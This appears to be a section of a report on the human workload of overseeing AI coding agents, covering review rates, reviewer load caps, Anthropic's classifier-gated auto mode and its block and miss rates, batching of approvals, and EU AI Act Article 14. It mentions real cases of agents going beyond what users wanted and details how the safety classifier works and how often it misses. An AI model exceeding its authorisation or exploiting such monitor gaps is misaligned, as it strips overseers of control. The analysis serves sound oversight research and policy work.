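Another measure of the demand on people is how much of a system's work they must review to reach a given reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a day, the first system would need 96 more reviews daily, a difference that a buyer comparing accuracy scores would miss.

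*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes an operating rule in which an organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer. It tracks the age of the queue, the time spent on each decision and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers. This load shedding is easier than in air traffic control, because controllers cannot pause an aircraft in flight. There is no trial to show how well the rule works.

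### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The approach with the most data is asking people only about consequential actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March, which lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without asking. A second AI model, the classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

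In Anthropic's early tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the planted commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

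Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, and the comparison is with paid testers who had little at stake. But a gap this large would probably remain in a fairer test. The company still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Reducing approvals may also give people more changes to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although keen users may have adopted it first. In the example with three agents, removing approvals saves 12 minutes an hour, but reviewing 25% more changes would add nine.

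Batching would let a developer answer several requests together. If the 36 hourly requests came in six groups, the developer would be interrupted six times an hour, but an agent might wait up to ten minutes for an answer. Approving a plan in advance avoids that delay because one decision covers many later steps, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. None of these studies measured whether people catch more dangerous actions when approvals are grouped than when they are separate.

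Automated first review saves some time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average duration of a review by 23%. Even if a reviewer's own working time per review fell by the same amount, someone with twice as many reviews would still have 54% more work (2 × 0.77 = 1.54). At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered most changes and reversions stayed flat, but automated review replaced some human reading as well as supporting it. A team that relies on automated review should occasionally have people check a random sample of the changes it passed.

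No trial has tested a cap on the number of agents per developer. The closest evidence comes from ParallelPilot, a tool that shows which agents need attention and how their tasks depend on each other. In an experiment with 16 developers, the tool increased the number of tasks completed per hour by 63%, and developers supervised one more agent at their busiest. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Developers can apparently supervise more agents without getting better at checking their work.

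A limit on the number of unreviewed changes would probably work better than a limit on the number of agents. Five agents fixing spelling mistakes may need less attention than one rewriting a payment system. If agents had to stop whenever three changes were waiting for review, the speed of human review would set the pace, and developers would have less reason to rush.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

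European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but sets no limit on one overseer's workload. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

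The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the closest it comes to addressing workload. It sets no minimum time per decision, no maximum number of systems per person and no test of whether overseers catch errors. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Too little time could count as a lack of support, but the text does not state this explicitly.

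These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

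Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most coding agents, because writing ordinary software is not on the list. If an agent helps write a hiring program, the article covers how people oversee the program in use, not how developers review its code. For systems it does cover, a regulator could argue that someone with five seconds per decision cannot oversee anything "effectively", and could ask the company to show how many planted errors its overseers catch.
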